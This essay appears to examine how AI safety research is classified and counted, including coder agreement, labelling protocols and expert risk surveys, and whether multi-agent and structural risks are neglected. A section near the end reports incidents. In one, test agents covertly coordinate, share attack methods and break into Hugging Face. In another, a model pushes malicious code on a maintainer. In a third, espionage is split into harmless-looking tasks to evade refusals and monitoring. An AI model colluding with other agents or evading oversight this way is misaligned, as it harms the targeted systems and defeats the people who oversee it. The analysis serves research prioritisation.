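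The right test depends on the question. Motive is the right test for Critch's complaint, which was about what people worried about extinction were working on, while content is better for measuring how much useful research exists. But motive is harder to judge, especially from an abstract. The low agreement in Silva and Oduro's check of how central safety was to each paper suggests this. Authors also have more reason to mention safety as it becomes fashionable, which could make research motivated by safety appear to grow even if the work itself hasn't changed.

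### Work outside the field called safety

Much relevant research belongs to other fields. The study of German petrol prices is economics. Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 work on cooperative AI, which Delaney and colleagues cite, is mostly game theory and partly concerns what happens when an AI system interacts with copies of itself. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) is about computer security. It classifies risks from the digital identities that organisations give to AI systems, including agents. Google DeepMind's proposal for safe markets of agents depends on such identities.

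Roytburg and Miller's method shows how a search can miss work like this. They first kept only papers that contained a term from their safety or ethics lists. The safety list includes "AI arms race" and "multipolar dynamics", but not "multi-agent", "cooperation" or "collusion". They then had a language model screen the remaining papers, with instructions to reject work on traditional cybersecurity threats and work that merely applies AI to another field. These rules are sensible for comparing two research communities, which was the study's aim, but would be poor for finding out how much anyone knows about collusion between algorithms.

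Even within AI research, a paper's vocabulary can keep it out of the count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes conflict and failed coordination between agents as new kinds of reliability failure. A paper that used the report's terms could end up in Silva and Oduro's reliability class, even though it covered the same subject as a paper on "multi-agent safety".

### Governance and structural risk

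Governance research is hard to classify for a different reason, because a given study may or may not concern competition and incentives. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies to see which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Almost none acknowledged the structural risks that developers might race at the expense of safety or that AI might concentrate power. The risks they acknowledged most often included discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy.

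One could reasonably call this study structural research, since disclosure rules would change companies' incentives. As a precedent, Saeri and colleagues cite a British requirement to report greenhouse gas emissions, after which listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. One could also say that the study is about corporate reporting and mentions structural risks only as two items on a long list. The second reading seems better to me, so I would give the paper a partial score for structural risk because I can't defend using it as the main label.

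*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses scores from a project that rated more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how fully each covered each of 24 risks. Good coverage required clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description. If research papers were scored this way, a reader could count only those that discuss competition or institutions in detail, without first deciding whether all governance research is structural.

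Published schemes also categorize these risks in incompatible ways. Slattery and colleagues put competition between developers, concentration of power and governance failures under socioeconomic and environmental harm, but they put multi-agent risk under AI system safety. Roytburg and Miller list arms races as a safety term but governance and regulation as ethics terms. A paper on how to regulate an AI arms race would probably match both lists and count as "mixed", as 609 of their 6,442 papers did.

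### New categories for old papers

People who classify papers often put older ones into categories that were defined later. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, from 2020, covers cooperation between AI systems, cooperation between AI and people, and the use of AI to help people cooperate. Only the first topic fits "multi-agent safety" as Delaney and colleagues later defined it, so whoever classifies the paper has to decide whether one topic out of three is enough to include it.

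The newness of a category also partly explains why Delaney and colleagues counted no papers on control. They knew of only one paper that explicitly used the idea, by Greenblatt and colleagues, but noted that its method was technically similar to earlier work in which models helped people evaluate other models. They classified that kind of work under human feedback, their largest category. Someone repeating the count today, when control is a familiar term, might move a few of those papers to control.

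A category can also keep its name while its contents change. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classified 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology. Explainability had nine papers in 2021 and 2022, two or three a year from 2023 to 2025, and 13 in 2026. The early papers were mostly about auditing a model's decisions, while the 2026 increase came from research on models' internal workings. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, much of the early work would count as reliability or ethics and much of the later work as safety.

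### How well coders agree

Few studies have tested whether people or language models can apply such categories consistently. The table below gives Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) for three that have. One of them, *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), compared people's and language models' ratings of how relevant 280 papers were to a review.

| Study | Judgement | Two people | A person and a model |
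|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Whether companies acknowledged any AI risk | 0.43 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Whether a paper is about privacy | Not tested | 0.88 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Whether a paper is about machine ethics and safety | Not tested | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| *Writing literature reviews with AI* | How relevant a paper is | 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.17 |

Agreement is higher on concrete subjects than on broad ones. In Gupta and colleagues' study, safety had the lowest agreement of the six subjects, although the two models matched the person on more than 90% of all decisions. The researchers attribute the low figure to overlap between subjects. For example, a paper on attacks that make a model less safe concerns both robustness and safety. The same overlap explains much of the range in the misuse figures.

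Language models sometimes do as well as people. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. But in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), three safety researchers scored the similarity of policy documents from 0 to 5, and the models' scores differed from theirs by one or two points, even though the researchers' own scores were close together. A model that works well on one task therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

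Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for two people deciding whether 120 papers belonged in their study. But 0.925 is the share of papers on which the two agreed (111 of 120), with no correction for chance. If about half of the papers passed, as in the study as a whole, kappa would be around 0.85, which is still high.

Slattery and colleagues did not have two people code each risk independently, and they acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders would apply their categories the same way. None of these studies reports how well coders agreed on the multi-agent label alone, or on which threat model a paper addresses.

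### A better protocol

A better count would label each paper's method and threat model separately. Slattery and colleagues classify risks in a similar way, with one scheme for the cause of a risk and another for the kind of harm. Their scheme for causes records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm and whether the harm is intentional. This separates misuse from misalignment fairly well, but no combination of these categories identifies structural risk, so threat models need their own labels. One label should be "unspecified", for papers that could serve almost any purpose.

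The table below shows how the labels might apply to four papers. The narrow count includes only papers that are presented as safety research and have multi-agent risk as their main threat. The broad count includes any paper that deals substantially with the risk.

| Paper | Method | Main threat | Other threats | Multi-agent: narrow | Multi-agent: broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues on removing knowledge | Unlearning | Misuse | Misalignment | No | No |
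| Greenblatt and colleagues on control | Monitoring | Misalignment | Multi-agent | No | Yes |
| *Melting Pot 2.0* | Tests of groups | Multi-agent | None | No | Yes |
| *Worse Together* | Experiments on groups | Multi-agent | None | Yes | Yes |

Two people should label the papers independently, using written rules. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for scoring safety papers. The coders practise on a paper outside the sample, a second person scores a subset, and each records a short reason for every score. When unsure between two scores, they choose the lower one unless the paper contains explicit evidence for the higher.

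Labelling all 2,328 of the tracker's papers in this way would take two people almost 400 hours in total, if each spent five minutes on a paper. A language model could do most of the work. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a model proposed a category with reasons, and one of the researchers accepted or changed it. This saves time, but a person who has already seen the model's answer may be inclined to agree with it. People should therefore label at least part of the sample before they see the model's labels.

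The checks also have to concentrate on rare categories, because a random sample would contain very few multi-agent papers. The measured share depends on how many true cases the model finds (its sensitivity) and how often it labels other papers by mistake:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Suppose the tracker's model finds 80% of multi-agent papers. If it also wrongly labels 0.5% of the other papers as multi-agent, its measured share of 1.9% implies a true share of about 1.8%. If it wrongly labels 1.5% of them, the true share is only about 0.6%. Silva and Oduro faced a similar problem and had a second model recheck all 254 papers that the first had identified as focused on race. The tracker's 45 multi-agent papers could be rechecked the same way. Checking a sample of papers that mention groups of agents but have another label could also find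 cases the model missed.

The definitions should stay the same for every year, so if the compilers add a category or change a rule, they should relabel the earlier papers before reporting a trend. They should also publish both the narrow and the broad results, and apply each definition to every topic. If they add economists' papers on collusion to the multi-agent count, for example, they also have to add comparable work from outside the safety community on robustness, security and the other topics in the total.

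## What the shares can be compared with

Even if every paper were labelled correctly, a count would not show whether the field did too little on a topic. A 2% share for multi-agent risk would be far too little if such risks made up a third of the danger, but perhaps more than enough if they made up a hundredth. One could compare the shares with how researchers divide the total risk among topics, with where experts think more research would help, or with the harms that have occurred and the risks that policymakers address.

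### How researchers divide up the risk

The best evidence from the early years is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers, most of them at leading safety and governance organisations, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to give the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios". The last column below is a new classification.

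| Scenario | What happens | Closest threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world | Misalignment |
| Influence-seeking | Several AIs learn by accident to seek influence, then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Misalignment, with several systems |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Misalignment, partly structural |
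| War | Developments in AI contribute to a catastrophic war between humans | Mostly structural |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | Misuse |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". (Separate medians need not add up to 100%.) The medians for war and misuse were therefore about the same as for a single hostile superintelligence, the danger most often associated with the field. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%.

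Counts of research from the time differ on whether it was more concentrated on misalignment than these answers were. In Kirchner and colleagues' collection, the four groups other than governance made up 88% of articles, well above 50%. In the 2021 donor review, technical work on single systems made up only 22% to 36%. The donor review covered many policy groups, while Kirchner and colleagues left out the forum where people write most about policy.

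The survey gives no direct standard for multi-agent risk, because none of its five scenarios is about conflict or collusion between AI systems. The influence-seeking scenario involves several systems, and its median of 10% to 12.5% is somewhat above the 6% or 7% of write-ups on multi-agent topics in the donor review. But the danger in that scenario comes mainly from each system's goals. The mismatch may be larger for misuse, which had a similar median but no tag of its own in the donor reviews. Nobody has counted the misuse research of those years well enough to be sure.

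Clarke and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion, that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others although respondents found it no more likely. They called for more analysis of the other scenarios. This supports the claim of neglect in analysis of how a catastrophe might happen, but it is weaker evidence of neglect in technical research, which can be useful in several scenarios at once.

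The answers are also uncertain. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and for every scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. In the LessWrong discussion of the survey, a reader noted that the definition of a catastrophe seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if one had been built. One of the researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions.

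Another reader tried to derive research priorities from the probabilities by matching each scenario to a field of work. The reader calculated that work on cooperation was half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems, a far smaller gap than in any count of research. One of the researchers doubted that the survey could support this calculation. The scenarios overlap, and some kinds of cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely, so fields and scenarios don't match one to one. The reader answered that uncertain estimates were still better than none.

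*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent survey that covers more risks and a wider range of experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated the 24 risks in Slattery and colleagues' scheme, each judging severity only for risks they knew about. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate assuming the world carries on as before and another assuming companies and governments take cost-effective precautions.

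| Risk | Carrying on as before | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These experts considered two structural risks about as likely to cause a catastrophe as misalignment. In the conference tracker, however, policy and strategy together made up 1.5% of safety papers, while alignment training made up 19.6%. Much structural work appears outside machine-learning conferences, so the real gap is smaller, but closing it would take a great deal of uncounted work.

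The experts did not rate multi-agent risk among the five most severe risks. One expert called it "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of its own, which would make any separate estimate too low. According to Saeri and colleagues, 109 of the 272 experts (40%) said they had expertise in multi-agent risks, compared with 125 (46%) for misalignment. Arb Research's estimates suggest that only 1% or 2% of technical staff work on aligning several AIs. Experts could claim as many areas as they liked, so many of the 109 probably know the subject without mainly working on it. Some experts also nominated themselves, and people who do that may be unusually worried.

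### Where experts want more research

More research may do little to reduce a serious risk, so in *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked about research topics instead of risks. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical topics between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did so. O'Brien and two of the seven co-authors worked at IAPS, the think tank that published Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers.

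Respondents gave each topic two scores from 1 to 5. Importance measured how far they agreed that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability measured how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then ranked the topics by a combined score:

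promise = average importance × average tractability

| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 7 | Multi-agent measurements and tests | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
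| 11 | Safety and unexpected behaviour in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 |
| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |

Of the 105 topics, 76 received enough ratings to be ranked. All the multi-agent topics were in the top 30, and three were in the top 11. In the same months, Open Philanthropy was inviting applications in 21 technical research areas, none devoted to risks from interaction among AI systems. This contrast is some of the better evidence that multi-agent work was getting less money than specialists thought it deserved.

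But only six or seven of these specialists rated each multi-agent topic in the table. If one of them had rated the importance of multi-agent tests one point lower, the topic would have dropped from 7th to 10th. O'Brien and colleagues also asked people to rate only areas they knew well, so the ranking partly compares how enthusiastic each group is about its own subject. Specialists did not always rate their own subject highly, though, and they put several topics in machine-learning theory near the bottom.

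The survey's results also support research on misuse. Tests for weapons-related abilities came second, tests of hacking ability fifth, and research on measuring the resulting cyber threats ninth. The survey provides no evidence about structural risk, because O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and research on AI's social setting.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers more of this subject but doesn't rank its topics. The 2025 edition divided research into assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth main area because incidents have shown that prevention alone is not enough. Most of that area covers monitoring, responding to incidents and building institutions for AI agents. This work would help society cope with failures and misuse, but only some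 of it would change the incentives that cause structural risk.

Multi-agent work has a smaller place in the document. The contributors call for ways to monitor groups of agents for coordinated misuse, and for adversarial tests of agents working together. "Multi-agent stability" is one of ten principles in a companion report on managing agents, which describes practice in this area as less mature than in others. However, the three topics that the executive summary lists as critical are misuse, models that anyone can download, and systems that undermine human oversight.

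### What policymakers cover

A small research share would matter less if governments already paid close attention to the risk. The MIT project mentioned earlier, which scored about 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, also compared how many documents covered each risk. Multi-agent risks were among the five least covered, along with AI welfare, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. The most covered were security weaknesses, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency.

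Structural risks are therefore among both the most and the least covered. Documents often deal with the failure of regulation to keep up with AI, but rarely with AI concentrating power, which the Delphi experts rated among the most severe risks. The high coverage of regulatory failure may be partly an error, because a language model did the scoring and the researchers found that it tended to mark a risk as covered wherever a document used the language of governance. Most of the documents also come from the US federal government, and many are only proposals.

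Policy attention is a poor guide to how much research a risk deserves, because lawmakers and researchers can overlook the same new problem. It is useful here mainly for showing that American policymakers were not making up for the small amount of multi-agent research.

### Incidents involving several agents

Hammond and colleagues partly attributed the lack of multi-agent research to the small number of multi-agent systems in use. That explanation is now weaker. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes three cases from the previous year.

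The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI agents were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test, but they set up a hidden message board, shared methods of attack and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some reasoned that they should carry on because other agents were doing so.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, during a test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in different test runs had coordinated through public code repositories. In the third case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used Claude for espionage. The group split the work into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to different agents, so neither the model's refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped it.

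It is less clear how much of the harm came from interaction. The espionage campaign was primarily misuse, carried out with several agents. At Hugging Face, the agents that found the message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models with weaker refusals. Still, the board gave agents methods they might not have found alone, and Anderson thinks the example of others made them more willing to continue. In an experiment by Anthropic, however, groups of agents found about as many software weaknesses as separate agents that processed the same amount of text, which suggests that interaction added little to their ability.

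Researchers had predicted much of this. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no member had alone. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* described rogue groups of agents and attacks split into harmless-looking parts. This small literature was enough to identify the danger, but not to get companies to test for it. Anderson found only two sets of multi-agent tests in the safety documents that companies publish with their models. He works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on the subject, so he has a reason to stress the gap, but readers can check his count against the documents.

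The share of all AI incidents that involve several agents would be a better measure than three prominent cases, which don't give a rate. But incident databases would be much less useful for measuring structural risk. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a large database built from news reports. A report counts as an incident only if it identifies a main actor, a type of event, an AI system, and a time or place. A gradual weakening of safety testing across an industry would rarely meet those conditions, because no one actor or event is responsible. Such a database could therefore contain few structural incidents even if structural harm were common.

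### Why research shares need not match risk shares

The best reply to all these comparisons is that the right amount of research depends on more than the size of a risk. It also depends on how much research can reduce the risk and on who else is working on it. A simple model shows how much these can matter. Suppose that each doubling of the people working on a topic removes the same fraction of its original risk, and call that fraction the topic's tractability. Then:

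benefit of one more researcher ∝ (risk × tractability) / people already working on the topic

The best allocation makes this benefit equal across topics, so no researcher could do more good by switching. For example, a field might have 100 safety researchers and only two topics, with misalignment making up 80% of the risk and multi-agent interaction 20%.

| Assumption | Best share of the field for multi-agent work |
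|---|---|
| Equal tractability, nobody outside the field | 20% |
| Multi-agent work twice as tractable | 33% |
| Multi-agent work half as tractable | 11% |
| Equal tractability, 15 outsiders already on multi-agent work | 8% |
| Half as tractable, with the 15 outsiders | 0% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a share of 6% or 7% could be about right for a risk three times that size, or far too small. Defenders of the field therefore need evidence on tractability and on work done outside it as much as critics do.

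The limited evidence on tractability doesn't favour the defenders. The three multi-agent topics near the top of O'Brien and colleagues' ranking scored between 3.86 and 4.14 for tractability. Two long-standing topics in single-system alignment, checking interpretability methods and getting models to reveal what they know, scored 4.00 and 3.25. With so few ratings, the safest reading is that experts saw no obvious reason to expect slower progress on multi-agent problems.

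The argument about outside work is stronger, because economists, game theorists and researchers on multi-agent learning have studied cooperation and collusion for decades. But someone has to adapt their results to current AI systems, so 15 of these outside researchers may count for fewer than 15 in the model. Companies will probably do some of the adapting for teams of their own agents, but they have less reason to study how those agents interact with a competitor's.

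It is harder to say what research could achieve on structural risk. The Delphi experts thought that precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, but Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected confidence in the precautions or just the fact that high estimates have further to fall. They also did not ask how feasible the precautions were. Companies and governments would have to take these precautions, and more papers may not lead them to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If this is right, society could be neglecting a structural risk even where researchers have given it a reasonable share of their time.
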